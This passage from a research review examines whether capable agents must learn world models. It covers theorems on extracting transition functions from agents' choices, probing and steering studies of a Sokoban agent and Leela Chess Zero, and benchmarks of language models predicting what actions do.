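Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. Written out as sequences of sub-goals, "at most 3 of 10 or more than 3 of 10" contains 1,024 alternatives, one for each order in which the tries could turn out. He needs only two sequences at a time, a run of successes or a run of failures. If the probability of success is 0.3, a perfect agent prefers three failures in a row (0.7³ = 0.343) to one success, but prefers one success to four failures in a row (0.240). These two choices alone place the probability between about 0.276 and 0.318.

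Richens and colleagues used goals of this kind in their experiment because they were easier to implement, though the error bounds were weaker. Cifuentes proves that for agents that don't randomise, the error falls in proportion to log n / n, faster than the 1/√n of the original bound. For imperfect agents, his proof again requires δ below 1/2, though he thinks this limit is probably unnecessary here.

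### When the agent can't see everything

Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that receive only partial information about the state. The result applies even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the true states. After its opening move, the agent can act at random, because it will eventually have taken action a in state s ten times. It may not notice this or ever find out whether it achieved the goal. Only the opening move requires knowledge, specifically of the probability we want to extract.

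Cifuentes points out that this might fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly. It would also fail if the goals referred to what the agent observes, because when all states look alike, an agent can achieve such goals perfectly without knowing anything about the transitions between states.

Nayebi studies goals about observations and reaches a weaker conclusion about the environment but a stronger one about memory. Different hidden dynamics can produce the same observations, so even a good agent's choices don't generally reveal the true transition function. But the agent must remember enough to distinguish situations that look alike and require different bets. Suppose two corridors look the same. Turning left leads to an exit with probability 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other, and the agent must bet on whether it will find an exit. If its memory doesn't distinguish the corridors, its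 average failure rate across them will be 0.44, however it bets. An agent with a lower failure rate must therefore remember something about how it got there.

### Adapting to a changed environment

The theorem is about new goals in an unchanged environment. The earlier *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) covers agents that must keep pursuing one objective after the environment changes. It shows that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, including which variables influence which.

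The proof again looks for the point at which a choice switches. Suppose infection causes fever in 80% of patients, and a doctor has to guess whether the next patient on a ward has a fever. She knows that everyone on the ward has been infected, and that a randomly chosen fraction f of patients received a drug that always removes fever. The chance of fever is 0.8(1 − f), so her best guess changes from "fever" to "no fever" when f reaches 0.375. From this switching point we can calculate the 0.8. If fever made people prone to infection instead, infecting everyone would leave the fever rate unchanged, and in general she would switch at a different point. Her guesses therefore also show which causes which. (This example is an illustration, but Richens and Everitt also use a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have had a new treatment.)

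Richens and Everitt prove that for almost all tasks of this kind, the best choices under all such mixtures of changes determine the complete causal structure of the variables that affect the agent's success. If the agent's choices are slightly worse than the best, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the shortfall. They assume that the agent knows what has changed, which strengthens the result because adapting to unknown changes is at least as hard.

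The main limitation is that the result assumes the agent's decision can't affect the environment. This fits the doctor, whose guess doesn't change who has a fever, but not the boat, whose heading changes where it goes. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to agents that do affect their environment, because the assumption mainly simplified the proofs. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper, "Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation", whose title indicates that it makes this extension.

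Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose the state includes both the weather and a barometer reading. The transition function gives the probability of each combination of weather and reading after each action, which is enough for an agent to plan for any goal. But it generally doesn't determine whether the weather moves the needle or the other way round. If somebody jams the needle at "fair", an agent has to know which one affects the other to realise that a storm may still be coming.

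These theorems do not cover individual counterfactuals, and Nayebi proves that even a perfectly recovered transition function generally does not determine them. An agent could be optimal for every goal in the theorems and still have no basis for deciding whether a particular failure was bad luck.

### Determining a model and using one

Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy determines the transition function, so learning the policy is informationally equivalent to learning a world model. The theorem doesn't show that the agent uses this model, for example to plan.

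An agent could be just a table that lists an opening move for each goal. For the ten-try goals with a probability of 0.3, the table contains "more than k" for k = 0, 1 and 2, and "at most k" for k = 3 and above. We can infer a probability of about 0.3 from these entries, although none of them contains that number and the agent never calculates it. The environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, so a table with about 20,000 entries could supply the opening moves for all the ten-try goals.

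Such a table contains an implicit world model, but an agent that uses it doesn't choose actions by predicting their outcomes, so the extracted probability isn't a grounded prediction. Changing one entry would change the agent's behaviour only for that entry's goal. If the agent instead planned with a stored probability, changing that probability would change its behaviour for every goal that depended on it.

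A real general agent is unlikely to work like the table. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so a table covering all of them would be impossibly large. A network of limited size would have to compute its choices, and a single stored transition function that serves every goal would be an efficient way to do it. This efficiency argument is a good reason to expect a capable network to contain a model, but it is not part of the theorem.

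Richens and colleagues also write that any sufficiently capable agent must encode a world model in its activations, because the agent's policy is a function of those activations. But the extraction combines the agent's choices under many goals, while the activations during a single run only have to contain enough information for one choice. To answer the question at k = 3, a network needs to compute which alternative is more likely, and it might do so without representing the value 0.3. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe will find transition probabilities in a network's activations, so this has to be tested by experiment.

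Extraction can also mislead when an agent isn't competent. If an agent knows its environment well but plans badly, its choices will understate its knowledge. An agent may also plan well with a false model. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure recovers an agent's model, correct or not, if the agent is nearly optimal by that model's standards. This could be useful for checking what an agent believes, but the coherence of the extracted probabilities isn't evidence that they match the real environment.

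### Do real agents meet the condition?

The original condition is demanding because δ is a worst case. If the agent always fails at even one achievable goal, δ equals 1 and the bound is worthless. The simulated agents all had this problem, and real ones surely do too. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) assumes that general agents can't perform equally well on every task. It therefore defines competence separately for each transition, so that an agent can be certified as knowing some parts of its environment but not others.

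Nayebi replaces the worst case with an average over the test goals, and also allows random policies. His bound on the average error has one part that shrinks as the number of tries grows and another that is proportional to the average failure rate and doesn't shrink. For one choice of a free constant in the bound, an average failure rate of 2% adds 0.03 to the bound. The averaged condition is more realistic than the worst-case one, and it helps explain why the extraction worked on agents that violated the worst-case condition.

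It is still difficult to check whether an agent satisfies either condition. The failure rate compares the agent with the best possible one, and calculating how well that one would do generally requires the true transition function. Researchers have that function in a simulator, but not for a robot in a hospital or a language model using a web browser.

The goals in the proofs are also unusual. Delivering parcels or fixing software may never require an agent to distinguish a probability of 0.3 from one of 0.4, so we can't conclude from the theorem that an agent that excels at these tasks has an accurate world model. Nayebi stresses that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent makes distinctions that its goals never test. Richens and colleagues think there are probably many other sets of simple tasks from which one could derive the same result, but nobody has yet shown that the tasks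 on which developers train and test their agents form such a set.

The assumption that every state can be reached from every other excludes irreversible actions, such as sinking a boat. The theorems therefore don't establish what an agent must know about the effects of these actions. Predicting those effects accurately is especially valuable because the agent can't learn them by repeating the action.

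The theorem gives limited reassurance about actions that an agent could repeat but never has, because the competence it requires already includes doing well at goals that involve those actions. For example, the greedy agent always takes the $5 option and values the untried $10 option at 0. If we asked it to try the $10 option ten times and bet on whether it would pay more than five times or at most five, its estimate would lead it to bet on "at most five". That bet always loses, so the agent's failure rate on this goal is 1. It therefore doesn't satisfy the theorem's condition, and the theorem doesn't apply to it. Success at other goals, such as collecting $5 every time, doesn't establish the required competence.

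## Do hidden activations predict the results of actions?

An agent's choices can reveal what it must know, but not what its network computes before it chooses. Researchers have studied these computations by using probes and activation interventions on networks that play games, where the rules are exact and a program can check any prediction.

The best-known early case is Othello-GPT, a transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2022 on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board. Probes could read from its activations which player held each square, and when the researchers edited this encoded board, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the edited position. So the network represented the state of the game and used it. But Richens and colleagues point out that work of this kind recovers a representation of states, not the environment's dynamics.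 Later studies of the puzzle game Sokoban and of chess looked for representations of the future.

### A Sokoban agent without a built-in model

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used levels with an 8 × 8 grid, four boxes and four targets in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent sees the whole grid, and nothing in the game is random.

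Their agent is model-free and uses DRC, a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its three layers each store 32 numbers for every square of the grid, and the agent updates these numbers in three rounds of computation before each move. The researchers trained it on 250 million steps of play.

Earlier behavioural evidence suggested that DRC agents plan. They do better at Sokoban than MuZero, an agent that searches through a learned model. Guez and colleagues, and later Taufeeque and colleagues (2024), found that DRC agents perform better when given extra computation. But complex habits might produce the same behaviour, so Bush and colleagues examined the agents' activations.

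They trained probes to read two things about each square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it

The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never, where "never" means not during the rest of the episode. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 episodes of the agent's behavior and tested them on another 1,000. The smaller probes received only the 32 numbers stored for the square, so they had 32 × 5 = 160 parameters. The larger ones received the numbers for the 3 × 3 block centered on that square and had 1,440 parameters.

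For comparison, the researchers trained similar probes on the raw board. They scored all the probes by macro F1, which gives each of the five answers equal weight, because most squares are "never" and a probe could otherwise score well by always answering that. The probes on activations scored far higher than those on the raw board at every layer. Giving the probes nine squares as input instead of one helped a lot on the raw board but hardly at all on the activations, so the network seems to store information about each square at the matching position in its activations.

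The comparison is limited because a probe that sees one square of the raw board can tell only what is on that square. Beating that probe shows that the network has gathered relevant information from other squares, which any sensible policy would require.

### Routes that grow from both ends

When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' outputs for the whole grid as arrows, the arrows usually formed routes that led boxes to targets. They call these routes the agent's internal plan. The plan often contained mistakes, such as a missing arrow, but most of them disappeared later in the episode.

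They inferred how the plan forms by watching the arrows change from round to round. Some routes start at a box and extend towards a target, while others start at a target and extend backwards towards a box. Several routes can extend in the same round. The researchers call this parallelised bidirectional search. It suits Sokoban because both ends of each route are visible from the start, so partial routes can meet in the middle. MuZero's search, by contrast, works forwards from the current position.

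The decoded plans sometimes changed from one round to the next. In one level, the first decoded plan sent a box down a short corridor to a target, which would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. Over the next few rounds, a longer route that avoided the corridor replaced the short one. In another level, the plan at first sent two boxes to the same target, although one of them couldn't reach any other target. By the fifth round, the plan sent the other box to a different target. These examples come from levels designed to make the process easy to see, and the researchers don't report how often such revisions happen in ordinary play.

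The effect of extra time to compute is better measured. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation in each episode. Over those rounds, the decoded plan steadily came closer to what the agent later did.

They also built levels in which one box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the near box onto the near target looks like progress, but it seals the corridor. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no extra steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two extra steps when it was 10, and three when it was 14. In examples with the longest corridor, a decoded path extended backwards from the far end. Once the path reached the mouth, the plan changed and the agent pushed the near box out of the way.

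### Steering the agent onto a longer route

The researchers edited the plan to test whether the agent uses it, which these observations don't show. Each trained probe contains a list of 32 weights for each answer. Adding the weights for "left" to a square's activations should make the network treat that square as one where it will go left.

The researchers used 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box by a short or a long route. Without interference, the agent took the shorter route. They added "never" to the squares of the short route and a direction to the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they did the same with random weights of similar size.

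| Layer edited | Long walk | Long walk, random weights | Long push | Long push, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits to the walk worked about a third of the time, but this rate varied widely between sets of random weights. Presumably, disturbing the short path is sometimes enough to make the agent avoid it. The trained weights still did much better in every case.

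The researchers also tried to help the agent on 200 trap levels that it never solved without extra time. They added either an arrow for stepping into the corridor or an arrow for pushing the near box aside. Both could make the agent solve levels that it otherwise failed, but the results depended on the layer. In the second layer, the arrow for stepping into the corridor was highly successful, while the arrow for pushing the box did no better than random weights.

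Planning-like behaviour also appeared at about the same time as the representations. Bush and colleagues saved 50 copies of the agent during the first fifth of its training. The copies whose activations gave better probe scores also tended to gain more from extra time before acting. They also found some evidence of planning in an agent with a different architecture and in a simplified version of Pac-Man. They say it is still unclear whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

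### Two moves ahead in chess

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. Leela normally combines its network with a search program that tries out sequences of moves, but the paper studies the network alone. The network has about 109 million parameters in 15 layers and chooses a move in a single pass. Like the Sokoban agent, it keeps separate activations for each square.

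They started with 900,000 puzzles, each with one winning move, and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move. A network that looks ahead should need information about h4 to choose the knight move.

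To test this, the researchers made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that altered Leela's preferred move but barely affected the weaker network. They ran Leela on both versions and copied the activations of one square from the altered run into the original. Copying the layer 10 activations of the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, even the most sensitive of the remaining squares gave an average fall of only 0.55, enough to go from 50% to about 37%.

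Attention heads are the components of a transformer that pass information from one position to another. One head in Leela often passes information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. That connection is one of the head's 4,096 numbers. Setting it to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 to zero.

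Other heads follow the legal moves of a particular piece, which might help the network compute what a rook on h4 would attack. The researchers stopped the heads for the piece making the third move from carrying information out of the square where that piece would land. In 60% of the puzzles they tested, this lowered the log odds of the network's top move by at least 1.5.

A probe that received the first move's square predicted the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same probe on an untrained network.

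*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found similar effects for the fifth and seventh moves, though the effects for the seventh were weak.

The Sokoban agent learned from its own moves and their results, whereas Leela's developers trained its network to match the output of a search run by an earlier version. For each position, that search used the exact rules of chess to try many moves that nobody went on to play. Leela's training data therefore covered rejected moves much better than a record of games would.

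### Predictions about the action the agent will take

The researchers labeled the Sokoban probes' data by watching what the agent did for the rest of the episode. A probe that matches these labels therefore reads an on-policy prediction of where the boxes will go. Such predictions are useful for forecasting the agent's behavior, but they don't show whether the network also predicts the results of actions the agent doesn't take.

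Suppose the agent is about to push a box right and could have pushed it down. The label for the box's square is "right". The network may have predicted the results of both pushes and picked the better one, or it may have settled on pushing right without representing anything about pushing down. A probe for the label would score equally well in both cases. The label "never" doesn't distinguish them either, because it applies to squares on a route that the network evaluated and rejected as well as to squares that were irrelevant to the problem.

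The interventions don't solve this problem. In Sokoban, an arrow stands for both an action and its effect, because pushing a box right always moves it one square to the right. Editing the arrow changes what the agent sets out to do. To show that the choice depends on a predicted result, a researcher would have to edit the predicted result and leave the action alone, for example by making the network encode that a push would trap the box.

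The original chess experiments have a similar limitation. Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles that Leela solved, so the third move followed a first move that Leela had chosen. They say they examined a single line of play and didn't test whether the network compares several.

### Evidence about rejected options

The vanished Sokoban routes are evidence that the network represents some options it doesn't take. The trap levels suggest why it drops them. The agent's plan changed when the path from the far end reached the mouth of the corridor, and adding an arrow there by hand could have the same effect. The network seems to respond to a conflict between a part of its plan that requires a square to be free and a part that puts a box on it. This comes close to predicting the result of the rejected push. But nobody decoded the blocked corridor itself from the activations, and Bush and colleagues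 inferred the network's evaluation of the push from how the plan changed.

In levels from which the agent had been removed, probes still found routes from boxes to targets, although nothing was there to push the boxes. An accurate on-policy prediction would have been "never" for every square, so the activations seem to encode what could be done and not only what will be done. However, these levels were very unlike the training levels, and in some of them the plan later disappeared for no known reason.

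Cruz tested whether Leela compares two lines of play. He found about 600 puzzles, out of four million, in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and each move had a clear continuation. He then altered the activations on the square where one line's third move would land. This often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line, as we would expect if its choice depended on where each line leads. The effects were fairly small, and the reported groups had only 36 to 111 puzzles each. Leela was also nearly undecided in these puzzles, so the alternative was a move it had almost chosen.

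The best evidence about a move the network clearly rejected comes from Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They passed the activations from each of Leela's layers directly to its output stage to see which move it would have chosen if it had stopped there. In many puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move, but Leela finally chose a different move. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved, and repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten ones.

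On puzzles Leela failed to solve, the probe still predicted the third move of the winning line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Setting the single attention connection to zero still reduced the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases. So Leela's activations contained the continuation of a move it didn't play. These labels are better than the Sokoban ones for testing predictions about unplayed moves, because they came from the puzzle's solution rather than from Leela's play.

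However, the rejected move was the best one on the board, and Leela had favoured it for part of the computation. The researchers also kept only puzzles in which Leela would find the remaining moves if given the first one. A chess player rejects most moves because the opponent has a good reply, and these experiments don't test whether Leela represents such replies. The evidence on replies in general is mixed. Probes can read the opponent's next move from the activations, but both Jenner and colleagues and Cruz found that altering the activations on the reply's square had little direct effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest this may be because the reply is usually obvious in their puzzles. After a move in chess, only the opponent's reply is uncertain, so that is the most informative thing to predict.

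### A correct prediction that loses

The forgotten puzzles are also evidence about whether an agent uses its predictions. Sandmann and colleagues found that 87.3% of them involved a sacrifice, and that Leela usually played a quiet move instead. Its later layers increasingly favoured moves that kept its own king safe and reduced the opponent's threats. When the researchers adjusted the activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 519 more with the same adjustment but failed 129 that it had solved before.

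Information about the winning line influenced the output, since removing it made the winning move less likely, but it did not determine Leela's choice. The training objective doesn't explain the error either. When the researchers ran the search that produces Leela's training data on these puzzles, an average of 93.1% of the search effort went to the winning move. Sandmann and colleagues conclude that a preference for safe moves, which is sensible in most games, carries over to rare positions where it is wrong.

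Leela has a second output that estimates the chance of winning from a given position. When the researchers gave the network the board after each of the two moves, this output rated the position after the winning move higher in 97% of the forgotten puzzles. So the network could usually rank the two outcomes correctly when given the resulting positions, but it didn't choose the winning move from the original position.

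When an agent's choices understate its knowledge, Richens and colleagues note, probing may still recover it. The forgotten puzzles seem to be an example.

### How a learned heuristic could do the same

A fairly simple rule could produce much of what Bush and colleagues saw. Suppose the network marks a square "push right" if the square to its right is already on a route to a target, no wall is in the way, and the agent has room to stand on the left. If the network applied this rule to every square in every round, routes would grow backwards from several targets at once. More rounds would produce longer routes, so extra time would help most in long corridors. Adding a mark by hand would change the marks around it. The network would never have to compute what the board would look like after a push. It could easily learn a rule of this kind, because its layers repeatedly apply the same small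 filter to each square and its neighbours.

This rule still involves some prediction. It works only because a pushed box moves one square and the agent has to stand behind it, so it contains part of the transition function in compressed form. Bush and colleagues call the agent's representations an implicit world model. A further question is how far this knowledge extends beyond routes to targets. When the researchers added a fifth and sixth box, the decoded plans still connected boxes to targets, and when a new wall blocked a route, the plans changed. The plans responded less consistently when a wall was removed to open a shorter route. In two of the five published examples, the plan did not use the shorter route.

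In chess, the alternative explanation is that the network has memorised many patterns. It might learn that a knight sacrifice on g6 is good when a rook can reach h4, without working out what happens in between. Such a pattern would link the two squares in the way Jenner and colleagues observed. Their selection of puzzles may have favoured such patterns. In 83% of the puzzles they kept, compared with 47% of the original set, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually because it captured a sacrificed piece. The results were weaker for the remaining 17%.

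Cruz likewise found that the main attention head mattered most for puzzles of this type, and even more when they ended in checkmate. But the head worked much the same way on the third, fourth and fifth moves as on the first, second and third, which suggests a more general mechanism than a list of memorised positions. Cruz says he can't tell for certain whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

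### Is the method circular?

Richens and colleagues raise a logical objection to using interventions as evidence of a world model. A researcher edits the activations she thinks encode the agent's model, and concludes that they do if the agent's behaviour changes sensibly. But Richens and Everitt showed that an agent needs a causal model to respond sensibly to changes. If the researcher assumes that the agent will respond this way, she has already assumed that it has a model.

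The best reply is probably that the researcher doesn't have to assume that the agent responds sensibly. Bush and colleagues measured how it responded, and the result could have been negative, as it was for the box arrow in the second layer, which worked no better than random weights. A sensible response is therefore a finding, and drawing a conclusion from it isn't circular.

The objection still applies to a researcher who counts only the edits that worked and dismisses the rest as badly made. It also limits how much she can conclude. Richens and Everitt's theorem covers agents that adapt to a large set of changes, while the Sokoban experiments tested a few kinds of edit in specially designed levels. The experiments support the claim that the agent uses its encoded routes, which is much narrower than the claim that it has a model of what every push would do.

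Richens and colleagues also point out that training a probe requires labels, so it can be unclear whether the model is in the agent, the probe, or both. Small probes and comparisons with untrained networks help distinguish these cases. A probe with 160 parameters can't do much computation, and the chess probe fell from 92% to 15% on an untrained network, which shows that most of its success depended on what Leela had learned. But the labels still determine what a probe can find, so a probe trained on an agent's later behaviour can find only predictions of that behaviour.

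### The missing test

A more direct test would get the probes' labels by simulating the actions that the agent didn't choose. Sokoban suits this test because its simulator is exact. A researcher could save the board at some point in an episode, make each of the four moves from there, and record what follows.

A probe could be trained to predict whether the agent could still reach the other boxes after a push, whether the level would still be solvable, or where the boxes would be after a fixed series of further moves. These would be better labels than whether the box moves at the next step, which is too easy because a probe could work it out from a few neighbouring squares. The probe would receive the activations and a candidate action, and the researcher would score it only on actions that the agent rejected. In a trap level, it should predict that pushing the near box onto its target would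 seal the corridor, even when the agent goes on to push the box aside.

If nine in ten rejected moves leave the level solvable, a probe that always predicts "solvable" is right 90% of the time, so the test should focus on positions where the rejected and chosen moves have different results. The researcher would also need to compare the probe with one trained on the whole raw board and one trained on the activations of an untrained network.

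A good score would show that the information is present, but a grounded prediction must also affect the choice and depend on what the network learned. To test whether the prediction affects the choice, the researcher could edit the encoded result of the rejected push, leave the encoded board unchanged, and see whether the agent now makes that push. To test whether the prediction depends on learning, she could train a second agent in a version of the game where boxes slide until they hit something. That agent's activations should predict different results for the same pushes.

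How often an agent has tried an action might also affect whether its activations predict the result. A skilled agent rarely makes a fatal push, so most of its experience of such pushes probably comes from early in training, when its moves were close to random. The network may not have retained whatever it learned from them.

A poor score would be harder to interpret, because the network might encode the results in a form that a simple probe can't read, or compute them only for actions that look attractive. The second possibility fits the existing evidence, since the rejected options researchers have found in activations were short routes, tempting pushes and strong chess moves. Such a network would have accurate predictions for the few alternatives it was close to choosing and none for the rest.

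## How well do language models predict the results of actions?

A language model can state its predictions in words, so researchers don't need a probe to read them. They can describe a situation and an action, ask what would happen, and check the answer by carrying out the action in a simulator or on a real computer. They can ask about rejected actions as easily as chosen ones. This tests what the model can predict when asked, but not whether it makes the same prediction when choosing an action.

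Language models also learn about actions from text written mostly by people. This text includes lab reports, repair manuals, bug reports and accounts of what would have happened if someone had acted differently. A model may thus have read about the results of actions it has never taken, whereas a Sokoban agent learns only from its own moves. Developers may then train the model on the results of its own actions. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) lists several methods that make the model predict those results explicitly.

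*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that a model can't predict text well by representing only the text's author, because what people write depends on events and on other people. A capable model would therefore need some understanding of the wider world. The paper also argues that simulating the world in more detail should improve next-word prediction less and less. This is a reason to expect models to know something about what actions do, but it doesn't guarantee that they can predict the results of any particular action.

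The meaning of a test score depends on the test's design. If the prompt contains the environment's rules, a correct answer may show only that the model can apply them. If the model has seen the situation before, it may have memorized the answer. And if the test includes only actions that capable agents usually choose, a high score is weak evidence that the model can predict the results of actions those agents reject.

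A model can use general facts it remembers and still make a grounded prediction. For example, a model that learned from thousands of recipes that sugar burns passes the test of learning, as does the model that had read sailors' accounts of the river. The problem arises when a model recalls one particular answer, or predicts the typical outcome whatever the action.

### GPT-4 and the text games

*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) made the first careful measurements, using 31 small text games about everyday science, such as filling a cup at a sink. GPT-4 received a list of every object and its properties, along with an action, and had to write the next state.

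To choose the actions, the researchers followed a winning path through each game and recorded every valid action at most one step away from it. The test therefore included many actions that a good player wouldn't take. They also separated an action's direct effect (the tap is on) from what the environment then does (water fills the cup). These are GPT-4's scores on cases where something changed:

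| | Whole transition | Direct effect | Environment's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules written by a person | 59.9% | 77.1% | 38.6% |
| Rules written by a language model | 59.0% | 76.1% | 44.1% |
| No rules | 54.1% | 70.8% | 24.4% |

(The columns cover different sets of cases, because not every action sets off a further change.)

Without rules, GPT-4 still predicted 70.8% of direct effects. The prompt included one or two examples from another game, but most of this success presumably came from training text about taps, stoves and doors. The rules helped more with predicting the environment's response. Most errors involved arithmetic, common sense or scientific knowledge.

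Four of the researchers tried the task themselves on the five games where GPT-4 was weakest. They scored 80% on a sample they had picked so that GPT-4 got about 50% right. They also pointed out that errors accumulate, so a simulator that is right 59.9% of the time at each step has less than a 1% chance of being right ten times in a row.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and it had no special training for this task. *From Word to World* (2025) found that language models trained on the dynamics of text environments can track the state over long sequences. Their robustness depended on the complexity of the environment and on how much of the possible behaviour the training data covered.

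### Terminals, websites and phones

More recent tests use real software. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team recorded capable agents at work on established benchmarks, then asked models to predict how the environment responded to each action. The test has 2,170 cases in seven areas. Here are some of the results, with the average over all seven areas:

| Model | Web search | Terminal | Software engineering | Websites | Average |
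|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35 | 59 | 64 | 55 | 57 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37 | 54 | 66 | 52 | 58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 | 52 | 59 | 53 | 55 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 31 | 55 | 64 | 49 | 55 |
| The same model after training to predict environments | 38 | 58 | 68 | 51 | 59 |

A score of 58 is an average grade out of 100, not the percentage of predictions that were right. Another language model, GPT-5.2, compared each prediction with the real response and graded it from 1 to 5 on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. The Qwen Team then averaged the grades and rescaled them to 100. Computed results had to match exactly, but details that no model could predict, such as a process number, only had to be plausible. Factual accuracy received the lowest grades, so the averages probably overstate how accurately the models predict what actions do.

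*Beyond State Consistency* (2026) raises a related problem with scoring predictions by how closely their text matches the real response. A prediction can match closely and still lead an agent to a different decision than the real response would. For example, a predicted terminal screen might be right in every line except the one reporting that the installation failed.

The prompts described each environment and its commands, but a model still had to work out the contents of files, the effects of earlier commands and the behaviour of programs. Web search was understandably the hardest to predict, since nobody can deduce today's search results from a query. The main limitation for our question is that capable agents had taken all of these actions, so the scores are evidence about the choices such agents usually make, not the ones they reject.

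Training a smaller model to predict only terminal responses also raised its scores on software engineering, web search and tool use by 5 to 12 points. This suggests it learned something general about how environments respond. But the training rewarded the model mostly for high grades on the same five criteria, and the gains appeared within ten training steps, so it may partly have learned which answers get high grades.

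The Qwen Team also checked predictions that an agent wrote in its reasoning while working in a terminal. Training on environment prediction raised the share that came true from 69.9% to 78.3%. In one task, the trained agent correctly predicted that a mail server would reject an unknown recipient before it looked up where to send the message, so changing only the routing would not help. However, the check compared each prediction with the response to the agent's next action, so it could not test predictions that led the agent to drop an action.

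### Six worlds that can be run again

A simulator can supply the missing responses. *World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test much like the one proposed above for Sokoban, but with written answers in place of a probe. Its "deduction track" has six cases, including a town on the eve of an outbreak, a leaking space station and an espionage network. A program runs each world by fixed rules with no randomness. The model controls one character and pursues a goal while other characters act and processes continue in the background.

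With each action, the model predicts everything that will change before its next decision. This is the action-interval prediction. It also submits a plan and predicts what will have changed 48 time units later, which is the look-ahead prediction. After important events and after every ten decisions, it may face a counterfactual question about what would be different if it had taken another action instead of its latest one. The program works out the true answer as follows:

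1. It restores the world to its exact state before the latest action, including anything the model couldn't see.
2. It carries out the alternative action, then any later commands from the record, without letting anyone change the plan.
3. It stops at the time the question refers to and compares this world with the actual one.
4. The answer is the list of fields that differ, each with its value in the alternative world. A field is a single recorded fact, such as whether a gate is open.

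This is an individual counterfactual, and it has a definite answer because the rules leave nothing to chance.

The score is field-level F1:

F1 = 2 × correct fields / (predicted fields + true fields).

If four fields differ and the model lists five, three of them correctly, its F1 is 6/9, or 0.67. A field is correct only if its value matches exactly, so predicting 41 patients instead of 42 counts as wrong. A model that always predicts no change scores 0.

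In the "open" condition, the model receives the detailed rules for its actions. In the "naming" condition, it receives a list of actions with brief descriptions and has to infer the rest from what happens. The look-ahead and counterfactual scores below combine the two conditions.

| Model | Action interval, open | Action interval, naming | Look-ahead | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.169 | 0.474 |
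| Kimi K3 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.148 | 0.593 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.225 | 0.397 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.159 | 0.466 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.143 | 0.323 |
| Qwen-3.8 Flash | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.145 | 0.423 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.156 | 0.405 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.087 | 0.232 |

The open scores mostly measure how well a model applies rules it has just read. The naming scores are closer to a test of grounding, because the model must use general knowledge and its own experience of the world. Every model did worse in the naming condition, though Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell by only 0.04.

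It is less clear whether the models learned the rules from experience. Learning should have raised their naming scores during an episode, but the average fell from 0.43 to 0.39. Later situations may have been harder, which would hide some learning. Still, the feedback may have helped mainly by giving the models the current state, so that earlier mistakes didn't accumulate.

In a separate part of the track, models predicted how the world would develop on its own, with no feedback. Without detailed rules, all eight models scored between 0.03 and 0.15. They were better at predicting which rules would apply (0.28 to 0.50) than what values would result. Chen and colleagues say these scores partly reflect prior knowledge and guessing, since the descriptions left out many of the numbers.

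### Why the look-ahead scores are lower

The models did better on counterfactuals than on look-ahead, even though counterfactuals are at the top of Pearl's ladder. This is probably because a look-ahead answer must list everything that changes over 48 time units, including what other characters do. A counterfactual answer lists only the differences between two worlds, so it leaves out any change that happens in both.

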